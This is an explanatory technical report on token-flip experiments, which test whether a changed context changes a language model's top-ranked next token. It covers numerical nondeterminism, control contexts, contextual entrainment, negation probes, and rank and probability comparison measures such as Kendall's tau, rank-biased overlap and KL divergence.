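# Token-flip experiments: testing whether a change of context changes a language model's top-ranked next token

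## What a token-flip experiment compares

A token-flip experiment tests whether changing the text given to a language model changes the model's top-ranked next token. The experimenter runs one model, with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), on the original text, called the baseline context, and on a changed version, called the altered context. If the top-ranked next tokens differ, the result is called a flip. The change may be as small as one deleted word. The experimenter usually wants to find out which parts of a context the model's output depends on.

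### From a context to a ranked list

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any context $C$, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. A logit can be any real number and means little on its own. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

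$$p(v \mid C) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. Sorting the tokens by probability, highest first, gives the ranked list. "All" has rank 1, so it is the top-1 token, and "the" is the runner-up. The top-k set is the first k tokens in the list, so for k = 2 it contains "all" and "the". Softmax never changes the order, so ranking by logit gives the same list.

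The margin is the logit of the top-1 token minus that of the runner-up, here 0.3. Softmax divides both tokens' exponentials by the same total, so the margin also equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_1 - z_2 = \ln \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

This is handy, because anyone who has only the two probabilities can still recover the margin.

To write text, a program picks one token from the list, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the top-1 token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so in the example it would pick "the" about a third of the time. Many systems also divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before softmax. Jurafsky and Martin show that a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59 and a temperature of 10 lowers it to .27, but "all" stays in first place because dividing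 every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order. A token-flip experiment therefore gives the same result at any temperature, and the experimenter does not need to sample.

### The test

Write $A$ for the baseline context and $B$ for the altered one. A flip occurs when

$$\arg\max_v \, p(v \mid A) \;\neq\; \arg\max_v \, p(v \mid B)$$

where arg max picks out the token with the highest probability. The result is a yes or a no about the identity of one token, which throws away a lot. A token that falls from 90% to 50% is still first, so there is no flip, even though the distribution has moved a long way. Two tokens at 30.1% and 30.0% can trade places after a disturbance that nobody would otherwise notice.

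The definition covers only the position right after the context. At later positions, if each run generates its own continuation, the two contexts differ after the first flip in their generated text as well as in the edit. To avoid this, the experimenter can use teacher forcing, a term from model training, where the model receives the correct preceding tokens instead of its own predictions. Here, both runs receive the same fixed continuation $y_1, y_2, \dots$, and the experimenter compares the top-1 token given $A$ and $y_{<t}$ with the top-1 token given $B$ and $y_{<t}$ at each position $t$. The flip rate is the share of tested positions where these tokens differ.

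In principle, an experimenter can attribute a change in the top-ranked token to the edited text, because nothing else could have caused it. A model's probabilities are a function of its weights and its context. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook points out that prompting does not update the weights; it changes only the context and the activations, the intermediate values inside the network. Without sampling, there is no random draw either. The same textbook states that greedy decoding always gives exactly the same string for the same model and context.

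On real hardware, the same prompt can produce slightly different logits on different runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server that runs a language model groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rerunning an identical batch gives identical results, but a user can't control how busy the server is, which affects the batch size.

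In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, in 16-bit arithmetic on each sequence alone, then alone again, then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs had the same top-1 token at every step. The batched run had a different one at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), all with a margin below 0.05. In a separate comparison of number formats over the same number of steps, 32-bit arithmetic produced no flips, while bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format common in deployment, produced 320, about 1%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar pattern across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with near-zero variance in 32-bit.

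Low-precision number formats also produce exact ties. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that in bfloat16 the two highest logits are exactly equal at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, and up to 6.21% for some pairings of model and text. At these steps no single token ranks first, so the software's tie-breaking rule chooses between the tied tokens.

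These rates are low, and an experimenter can lower them further by using 32-bit arithmetic and keeping the batch the same. Running the baseline context twice is a quick check, but it probably misses some rounding effects. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that in one setup batching disturbed more than half of steps at a sequence length of 256 and none at 512. Deleting a word changes the sequence length, so in principle it can change the rounding as well as the text.

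### A published flip, worked through

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, delete single words from a model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer) and examine the effect on the next-token distribution. In their opening illustration, they delete only the word "and" from the context.

| | With "and" | Without "and" |
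|---|---|---|
| Probability of "complete" | 14.4% | 8.5% |
| Probability of "significant" | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Log-ratio, "complete" over "significant" | +0.17 | -0.35 |

Deleting "and" changes the top-1 token from "complete" to "significant", so this is a flip. The probability of "significant" stayed at 12.1%, and it ranked first only because "complete" fell below it. The 5.9 points that "complete" lost went to other tokens, none of which rose above 12.1%. Someone who recorded only the two top-1 tokens might well wrongly conclude that the deletion made "significant" more likely.

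The logit of "significant" may have changed even though its probability held steady. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the logit could have risen or fallen if the other logits moved to match. The probabilities do determine the difference between the logits of the two words, which changed by about 0.53, from 0.17 in favour of "complete" to 0.35 in favour of "significant".

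Neither word ever had a probability close to 50%. Under sampling, "complete" would have appeared about one time in seven before the deletion and one time in twelve after it, a real difference but hardly a switch from one word to another. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, the change in order definitely changes the text.

Jiang and colleagues delete whole words, but a model predicts tokens, and one word may take several. They therefore compare the first token of the target word, the only one that the model predicts from the preceding context alone. They call a word like "and" a pivot word if deleting it causes a flip that involves the token the model actually wrote.

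### Other results reported as flips

"Token-flip experiment" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Papers use the terms "flip rate", "top-1 change" or "pivot word", and they also use "flip" for several things that this report does not count as flips.

Many studies count changed answers. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) edits a model's input without changing its meaning and studies the "flipped samples". Like a token-flip experiment, this compares a single model in two contexts, but it looks for a change in the final answer, which may come hundreds of tokens later. A token may flip early on and still lead to the same answer in different wording, and the answer may change even when the first token after the prompt is the same in both runs.

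Other work keeps the context and changes the model. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares models with compressed copies of themselves. Accuracy mostly changed by no more than 1%, but one 4-bit compression scheme changed 8 to 16% of the answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Felicio makes this kind of comparison token by token under teacher forcing. The formula for a flip has the same form as the one above, but the two distributions come from two sets of weights. These results help with the mathematics of flips, but they cannot show which words in a context matter.

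The top-ranked token can also flip between layers within a single run. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into logits. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers too, which gives a provisional top-1 token for each layer. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such techniques for non-experts, warns that a token that leads at layer 10 may be overwritten later. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained variant of the lens and defines a "decision flip rate", the share of provisional top-1 tokens that differ from the final prediction. In the open model Pythia-6.9B, when the first layer's provisional token is one of the ten most frequent tokens, it differs from the final prediction about 80% of the time. This figure describes how the prediction changes across layers while the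 context stays the same, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to context.

*Fragile Reasoning* combines the lens with the two-context test to look for the earliest layer at which the top-1 token differs between the original and the edited input.

Papers use the term "token flip" for different comparisons. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty use it for a change caused purely by batching, with the context identical. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) uses "token flipping" in connection with shifts in tokens' log-probabilities after one reinforcement learning update, which changes the model's weights. For any reported flip rate, it is worth checking what differed between the runs and what the experimenters compared.

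### What a single flip leaves open

In the example of the deleted "and", "complete" led by a margin of only 0.17 before the deletion, which suggests a near tie, where a slight disturbance can reverse the order. As a rough yardstick, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching in bfloat16 shifted the margin by less than 0.375 at 99.9% of steps. They used a different and smaller model, so the comparison is loose. It suggests that rounding could occasionally overturn a lead of 0.17 but would not normally produce a swing of 0.53, so the deletion very likely had an effect.

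It is much less clear whether "and" was special. With such a small lead, deleting another word or swapping in a synonym might have had the same effect. Finding out requires making control edits, which are changes to the context that should not matter, and counting how often they also cause flips. The flip also doesn't show whether the final answer changed, since the model may reach the same answer whether the sentence continues with "significant" or "complete".

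## Building the baseline and altered contexts

When Jiang and colleagues deleted "and", they removed a conjunction, but they also shortened the context by one word and brought together two words that had been apart. Every alteration has side effects like these, and one of them, rather than the intended change in meaning, may cause a flip. The experimenter can choose alterations with few side effects and run extra contexts that have the same side effects without the change in meaning.

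### What each alteration changes

Adding a sentence before a prompt lengthens the context and moves every original token to a later position, which can affect the model's output. The sentence also adds new words, and a word may rise in the ranking merely because it has appeared in the context. A filler sentence with the same number of tokens controls for length and position, but the new words need a separate control.

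Replacing a word keeps the context's length only roughly constant, because words differ in how many tokens they take. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Llama See, Llama Do* that in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, "Berlin" is a single token, while "Abuja" takes at least two, starting with "Abu". Swapping one for the other shifts the position of every later token. To avoid this, experimenters can run both versions through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and choose words with equal token counts.

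A replacement also changes which words usually come next. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, illustrate this with a student who listens to Einstein's lecture. The continuation "he learned the theory of" makes "relativity" much more likely than "he studied the principle of" does, although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Across their sample, such rewording lowered the log-odds of the answer token by more than 1 in 82.4% of cases for Llama 2-7B and 52.9% for a 7B DeepSeek model. They then removed the evidence from the prompt, for example by changing "Einstein's" to "Lily's", and the original wording still gave Llama 2-7B log-odds 2.24 higher on average than the reworded version.

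Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may choose such phrases intentionally to help it reach the answer. It seems more likely to me that the model produces "theory of" because those words often come before "relativity" in ordinary text.

They also kept only wordings that had already led Llama 2-7B to the target answer, which favours those wordings over any rewrite. The sample looks small too, since every percentage they report is consistent with a total of 17 prompts. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a synonym is neutral.

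Deleting a word shortens the context and often leaves a sentence that nobody would write, so a flip may reflect broken grammar. A careless deletion can also leave a stray space at the end of the prompt. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so the stray space changes which tokens can sensibly come next.

Negating a statement usually adds a single word, which hardly changes the length but greatly widens the range of sensible continuations. For example, "The capital of France is" has one right answer, but adding "not" allows thousands, and many natural continuations are no longer cities.

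A chat template turns a conversation into one long text, with special markers showing where the system message, the user's turn and the model's reply begin. Adding a persona or instruction as a system message, such as "You are a doctor", can therefore add markers as well as words. Some templates also insert a default system message when the experimenter supplies none, so the baseline may contain an instruction they didn't write. The first token of the reply is a poor test of whether the answer changed, because "You are a pirate" might change that token from "The" to "Arr" without changing the answer. It is safer to give both contexts system messages of the same length that differ only in the role, and to supply the opening words of the reply so that the answer comes next.

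### Early tests with negation and misleading words

Kassner and Schütze (2019) made comparisons of this kind in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, before today's chat models existed. They tested five models, including two sizes of Google's BERT, on fill-in-the-blank questions from LAMA, a collection of factual queries. BERT predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it, whereas a chat model predicts the next token from only the text before it.

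For the negation test, they inserted a word such as "not" into each prompt and compared the two ranked lists of answers. They measured the share of pairs with the same top-ranked word, which is one minus the flip rate, and Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two lists have the same order. On the largest group, about 20,000 facts from Wikidata, ELMo 5.5B kept the same top word in 89.4% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.96. BERT-large kept it in 45.0%, with a correlation of 0.85. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Its log-probability for "Plato" rose from -1.5 after "Platonism is named after" to -0.24 after "Platonism is not named after".

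A high correlation between a model's lists of predictions for a statement and its negation might mean only that similar statements produce similar lists. To check, Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of statements with the same template but different answers, such as those about Einstein's and Newton's birthplaces. In all but two groups of facts, the lists for these pairs correlated less strongly than the lists for a statement and its negation.

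They concluded that the models barely distinguished a statement from its negation. A high flip rate would not have proved that the models did distinguish them, because nonsensical changes count as flips just as sensible ones do. On dates of birth, BERT-large's top word changed in 99.7% of pairs, but the phrase "not born in" followed by a date is rare in ordinary text, and the predictions were often nonsense. On capitals, "is not" changed the top predictions from cities to words like "listed" and "known", which is how a person might continue the sentence.

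Kassner and Schütze's mispriming test put a misleading word and a question mark in front of each question. For example, BERT-large completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so every wrong answer after the change was a flip.

| Text placed before "Munich is located in" | How they chose the word | Flips, 7,034 Wikidata facts | Flips, 386 birthplaces |
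|---|---|---|---|
| "Dinosaurs?" | At random | 22.1% | 11.7% |
| "Somalia?" | Right answer to another question of the same type | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| "Prussia?" | Wrong answer that ranked high in the baseline | 59.9% | 99.5% |
| "Prussia?" and 20 neutral sentences | As above | 41.2% | 98.4% |

The random word acts as a control edit, and even that overturned about a fifth of the Wikidata answers. Words like "Prussia" already ranked high in the baseline, so their flip rates partly reflect smaller margins. The figures come from 2018 and 2019 models and are weak evidence about current ones. Even among those older models, BERT could overcome its weakness with negation. After further training on labelled true and false sentences from an artificial corpus, it classified unseen ones with 100% accuracy.

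### Contextual entrainment

Later models show a related effect without a misleading question. Llama-3.1-8B ranks "Europe" first after "Greece is located on the continent of", but ranks "Asia" first when "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia." is added in front. Niu and colleagues call the underlying tendency to give a higher score to tokens that have already appeared in the context, even irrelevant ones, contextual entrainment. It doesn't always change the top token. When they added only the word "Asia", or a sentence calling Asia the largest continent, "Europe" stayed first and "Asia" stayed second.

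They measured the effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 15 types of fact, such as capitals and the colours of fruit. The added text was a true sentence of the same type as the question, a true sentence on an unrelated topic, or one token drawn at random from a corpus of American English. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B, without and with the added text, were:

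| Added text | Logit of the added word | Probability of the added word | Logit of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sentence, same type of fact | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.5% → 3% | 16.72 → 17.47 |
| True sentence, unrelated topic | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 16.68 → 15.45 |
| One random token | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 16.69 → 15.52 |

The random token's logit rose in all five models, by between 1.44 in GPT-2 XL and 4.33 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. A random word has no factual link to the question, so most of the gain must come from the word's presence in the context. Meaning still affects the size of the gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, a false sentence such as "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of its final word by 4.72, compared with 3.70 for a true sentence.

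These shifts are large, but the correct answer usually starts far ahead. On questions about capitals, a distracting sentence raised the wrong capital from an average rank of 1,757 to 37.5, while the correct capital's average rank stayed at 1.00. Counting only flips would have shown almost no effect.

It also matters whether the false sentence is about the subject of the question. Niu and colleagues put a false claim about Japan before a question about Greece. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, put "The capital of Germany is Munich." before a question about Germany's capital, so the context supports a different answer. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the boost from such false sentences fell from 9.69 logits in the smallest model (111 million parameters) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion), while the boost from random tokens rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia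 family showed the same two trends. Within these families, a control for mere mention is therefore more necessary for larger models, though neither family goes beyond 13 billion parameters.

Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, produce part of the effect. Niu and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads for a small set that drives entrainment and found 36 for questions about capitals. With the distracting sentence present, the correct capital's logit was on average 7.69 higher than the wrong one's. Setting the output of those 36 heads to zero raised this lead to 13.20, more than the intact model's lead of 10.76 without the distraction.

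Other types of fact gave different sets of heads, each containing 2.9% to 10.7% of the total, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the type of fact. Their repeat runs weaken this conclusion, because in five searches on capitals alone, any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had found. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested the same model on 19 types of relation and found substantial sharing. On average, heads found on a mixture of relations restored 1.46 times the lead that the distraction had removed, compared with 1.40 times for heads found on the relation being tested.

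Entrainment makes it easy to mistake copying for understanding. Suppose an experimenter adds a document that contains the answer to a question, and the top-1 token flips to that answer. The model may have used the information in the document, or it may have raised the probability of a word that had just occurred. If it was copying, the word on its own, or a sentence denying the answer, could have caused the same flip. Longer answers have the same problem. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where "Paris is part of France." precedes a question about Tokyo's country. The sentence about Paris becomes a more probable reply, and "Tokyo is part of Japan." becomes less probable.

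A flip is harder to attribute to copying when the new top-ranked word doesn't appear in the added text. After "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B ranks "the" first and "love" second. When "In Russia, the primary language is Russian." is added in front, the model ranks "Spanish" first. "Spanish" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the added sentence presumably helped by making clear that "language" was meant literally.

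### Naming the competing tokens and the decisive word in advance

A flip is easier to interpret if the experimenter names two competing tokens before running the model. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where "Apple" is the factual token and "Google" the counterfactual one. The baseline is the final unfinished sentence alone. They meant to keep only cases where each competitor is a single token and the model completes the baseline correctly. In the altered context, the factual token scored higher than the counterfactual one in only 4% of cases for GPT-2 small and 30% for Pythia-6.9B.

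With two named tokens, the experimenter can track the difference between their logits even when their order doesn't change. But "Google" can have a higher logit than "Apple" while a third token ranks first, so the experimenter still has to check the whole vocabulary to confirm a flip.

The baseline needs checking too. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reran the experiments and found that the factual token ranked first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 baselines. In the rest, the factual token was not in first place, so the added sentence could not have displaced it. They built new sets in which the factual token ranked first in the baseline, and kept only prompts where one of the two competing tokens ranked first after the change.

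On the new set for GPT-2 small, the factual token won 5.0% of the time. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), it won 49.8% of the time. The two sets of prompts don't match exactly, but the gap is wide enough that much of the original effect probably came from repeating a sentence almost word for word. Changing the instruction had a much smaller effect. The factual token won 6.4% of the time with "Assess" in place of "Redefine", 3.4% with "Fact Check" and 1.9% with "Review". If GPT-2 small had followed the instruction, "Fact Check" should have made the factual token win more often. The model is small and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so these results are weak evidence about system messages in chat models.

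Dotsinski and colleagues also found that many prompts contained the factual answer. Over half of the prompts in the original GPT-2 set were about cars or computers, and most of the product names in them begin with the maker's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Copying from the prompt could therefore produce the true answer as easily as the false one.

Minimal sentence pairs let the experimenter commit in advance to the word that should matter. The two sentences differ in only one or a few words, which Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) call pivotal tokens in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*. Jiang and colleagues' pivot words are different, because deletion identifies them only after the run. One prompt in the Prins and Punzo paper presents "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" as ambiguous and "Andrei approached the person who had a green chair" as its unambiguous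 counterpart. The other prompt swaps the two sentences. Both prompts contain the same words, so the presence of a particular word can't explain a difference in how the model responds to them.

Prins and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, rather than counting flips. If the four models they tested had relied on the expected cues, nearly all the difference in perplexity should have come from the pivotal tokens. On two grammar tasks, these tokens accounted for at most half of the difference, even though the models scored well on one of the two. On the ambiguity task, they sometimes accounted for all of it. A correct result on a minimal pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the chosen word caused it.

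### A four-context design

A small experiment can combine these precautions. The prompt is "Ruth's office is now in the city of", and the target token is "Lisbon". Ruth is invented, so the model has no stored fact to recall.

| Context | Sentence before the prompt |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Altered | "Ruth opened her office in Lisbon last year." |
| Filler | "Ruth cleaned her office in August last year." |
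| Mention only | "Ruth closed her office in Lisbon last year." |

All three added sentences have eight words, and the experimenter should check that they also have the same number of tokens. The filler controls for the effect of putting any sentence of this length and form first. The mention-only sentence contains "Lisbon" but gives no reason to think it is the present location. It differs from the altered context only in one word, so any difference between their results should come from "opened" versus "closed". If "Lisbon" already ranks first in the baseline, the experimenter needs a different city.

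| Top-1 token after the filler | After "closed" | After "opened" | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as baseline | Not "Lisbon" | "Lisbon" | The verb affected the choice, as its meaning would predict |
| Same as baseline | "Lisbon" | "Lisbon" | Mentioning "Lisbon" was enough, so copying could explain the flip |
| Different from baseline | Any | Any | The baseline order is fragile, and other flips need caution |
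| Same as baseline | Same as baseline | Same as baseline | Neither sentence overcame the baseline's lead |
| Same as baseline | "Lisbon" | Not "Lisbon" | Something other than the intended meaning is at work |

When "Lisbon" ranks first after both verbs, its lead may still be much larger after "opened", which would mean the verb had some effect. When nothing flips, the logit of "Lisbon" may still have risen by several units, as the logits of the wrong capitals did in Niu and colleagues' experiment. The experimenter should therefore record the logits of "Lisbon" and of the baseline's top-1 token in all four contexts.

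Even the most favourable pattern could have a simpler explanation, because "opened" may appear with a city name more often than "closed" does in ordinary text. Repeating the test with other names, cities and pairs of verbs makes it less likely that the result depends on the particular wording. A stricter version uses "Ruth moved her office from Toronto to Lisbon" and "Ruth moved her office from Lisbon to Toronto", so both cities appear in both contexts. A model that copied the last city mentioned would get both right, so half of the items should put the destination first, as in "to Lisbon from Toronto".

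## Comparing token identity and rank in the top-k lists

In the Lisbon experiment, an added sentence might raise "Lisbon" from rank 400 to rank 2, and the flip test would still record no change. To detect such movements, an experimenter has to compare more than the first entry of each list. Many measures for doing this come from research on search engines, where the lists contain web pages instead of tokens. These measures can give very different results for the same pair of lists, so it helps to try them all on one example.

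### Five tokens in two contexts

Suppose a vocabulary has only five tokens, and a model gives them these probabilities in the baseline context A and the altered context B:

| Token | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in A | .40 | .30 | .15 | .10 | .05 |
| Probability in B | .34 | .38 | .05 | .08 | .15 |
| Rank in A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank in B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

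The flip indicator is 1 if the top-1 tokens differ and 0 if they match. Here it is 1, because a ranks first in A and b ranks first in B. It would also be 1 if a had dropped to last place in B.

The rank in B of A's top-1 token distinguishes these cases. Here it is 2. A rank of 1 would mean no flip, so this rank shows both whether the top token changed and how far A's top-1 token fell. The reverse measure, the rank in A of B's top-1 token, shows how far that token rose. It is also 2 here, but if B had ranked e first and a second, a would have fallen one place and e would have risen four. Neither rank depends on the order of the remaining tokens.

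Top-k overlap is the number of tokens that the two top-k sets share, divided by k. For the top-3 sets {a, b, c} and {a, b, e}, the overlap is 2/3. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both sets, which gives 2/4 = 1/2 here. If two sets of size k share m tokens, their Jaccard similarity is m/(2k − m). For a single position, either measure therefore determines the other, so there is little reason to report both.

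Overlap and Jaccard similarity don't depend on the order of tokens within the sets. The top-2 sets here are identical, with an overlap of 1, even though the top-1 token flipped. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) raises the same objection for search results, because a list of ten results and its reverse would count as very close.

### Measures of order

Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of tokens in the two lists. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it equals 1 for identical lists and -1 for reversed ones. In the example, five tokens form ten pairs, and four of them change order between A and B (a and b, c and d, c and e, and d and e), so tau is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Fagin and colleagues use the same name for the number of reversed pairs, which is 4 here, so it's worth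 checking which version a paper reports. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each token moved, which in the example is 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 6, out of a possible 12.

The flip accounts for only one of the four reversed pairs, and tau gives it no extra weight. Kumar and Vassilvitskii point out in *Generalized Distances between Rankings* that neither tau nor the footrule weights a change by its position in the list. This is a serious problem with a real vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs, nearly all of them between tokens the model would almost never produce in that context. If the first two tokens trade places and nothing else changes, tau falls by less than a billionth. Spearman's rank correlation has the same problem to a lesser degree, which is why it stayed high for BERT-large in Kassner and Schütze's negation test even though most of the top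 words changed.

Average overlap is the mean of the top-k overlaps at every depth from 1 to some limit. In the example, the overlaps at depths 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 1, and their mean is 0.68. This measure gives more weight to the top of the list because higher-ranked tokens count at more depths.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO), which uses the same overlaps but gives them weights that shrink with depth:

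$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} \, \frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top-d sets and p is a number between 0 and 1. One can picture a reader who looks at the first entry and continues to each further entry with probability p. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few ranks.

An RBO score is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives p, because p determines how much a flip lowers the score. If two lists are identical except that the first two tokens are swapped, the overlap is 0 at depth 1 and 1 at every other depth, so RBO equals p. The flip lowers RBO from 1 to 0.9 with p = 0.9, and to 0.5 with p = 0.5. In the five-token example, if full agreement continues below depth 5, RBO is 0.85 with p = 0.9 and 0.44 with p = 0.5.

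### Lists that stop at rank k

Experimenters often have only the top k tokens from each context. With k = 3, the list for A lacks e and the list for B lacks c, so the ordinary Kendall's tau doesn't apply.

Fagin and colleagues infer as much of the order as they can from the incomplete lists. A's list has a ahead of c, and B's list contains a but not c, so a must be ahead of c in B as well, and the pair agrees. Tokens c and e are each in only one list, so c must be ahead in A and e must be ahead in B, and the pair counts as reversed. The order is unknown only when both tokens are in one list and neither is in the other. For those pairs, Fagin and colleagues add a penalty between 0 and 1, where 0 is the optimistic choice and 1/2 the neutral one. No such pair occurs in the example, so the distance is 2, one for each reversed pair (a and b, c and e).

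*An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) describes a simpler method for the footrule that places every missing token at rank k + 1. In the example, c and e appear to move one place each instead of two, and the total drops from 6 to 4. With a real vocabulary the error can be very large, because a token that falls to rank 4 and one that falls to rank 40,000 both count as rank 4.

Webber and colleagues designed RBO for incomplete lists. They calculate a lower and an upper bound on the score from the visible part of the lists, and these bounds can only get closer as more of the lists becomes visible. With p = 0.5, the score for the two top-3 lists is between 0.39 and 0.46. This range is narrow because most of the weight is in the first three ranks.

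### Measures of probability

None of these measures depends on the gaps between the tokens' scores, so a near tie and a large lead produce the same ranks.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the example it is (0.06 + 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.18, which means that 18 percentage points of probability moved from a, c and d to b and e.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of each token's two probabilities and averages it, using one of the distributions as weights:

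$$D_{\text{KL}}(A \,\|\, B) = \sum_v A(v) \ln \frac{A(v)}{B(v)}$$

The divergence from A to B is 0.126 in the example, and the divergence from B to A is 0.127. The two can differ far more. If B gave all of c's probability to e, the divergence from A to B would be infinite, because c would have a probability of zero under B but 0.15 under A. The divergence from B to A would be only 0.29.

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this by computing the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, then taking the mean of the two results. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Here it is 0.030.

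A second altered context, B′, shows more clearly how measures of rank differ from measures of probability. Suppose B′ gives the five tokens probabilities of .58, .20, .11, .07 and .04, in the same order as A.

| Measure | A and B | A and B′ |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Yes | No |
| Rank of A's top-1 token | 2 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 1 |
| Jaccard similarity of the top-3 sets | 0.5 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.2 | 1 |
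| Average overlap to depth 5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| KL divergence from A | 0.126 | 0.066 |
| JS divergence | 0.030 | 0.016 |

Every measure of rank shows no change in B′, although the probability of token a rose by 18 percentage points. The two changes are equally large in total variation distance. KL and JS divergence are higher for B, mainly because they depend on the ratios between old and new probabilities, and in B the probability of c fell to a third of its earlier value while that of e tripled.

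A sensible minimum is to record, at each position, the top-1 token in each context, the probabilities of both tokens in both contexts, and one measure over the whole distribution. A comparison of A and B would then include the flip and how narrow b's lead was. Finding how small a change in the scores can produce such a flip is a separate calculation.

### Unshifted, marginal and shifted tokens

Grouping ranks into classes makes them easier to summarise over thousands of positions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced three classes to study alignment tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 queries by greedy decoding. They gave the same text to its base model, Llama-2-7B, and looked up where each token of the answer ranked in the base model's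 list at that position.

| Class | Rank in the base model's list | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower in the list | 7.8% |

The shifted tokens mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Factual content, such as the dog breed that answered one query, was mostly at unshifted positions. The differences were largest at the start of an answer, and after about the fifth token the average rank in the base model's list was below 5.

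Lin and colleagues compared two models on the same text, so their percentages don't measure how often a changed prompt changes a token's rank within one model. Their classes are still easy to apply to one model in two contexts. The experimenter generates a continuation in the altered context, feeds it to the same model after the baseline context, and looks up each token's rank in the baseline predictions. In the five-token example, the altered context produces b, which ranks second in A, so the position is marginal.

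The fixed continuation affects the result, though, because each forced token makes the following ones easier to predict. Later positions may therefore agree even if the model would have written something else on its own. Lin and colleagues found that the base model could write the answer fluently once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The". Text generated in an altered context may well have the same effect in the baseline context, so a high share of unshifted tokens doesn't mean that the two contexts would lead to similar answers.

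The boundary at rank 3 is also arbitrary. A token at rank 4 may have a probability of 12% at one position and 0.01% at another, though Lin and colleagues describe shifted tokens as unlikely to be sampled.

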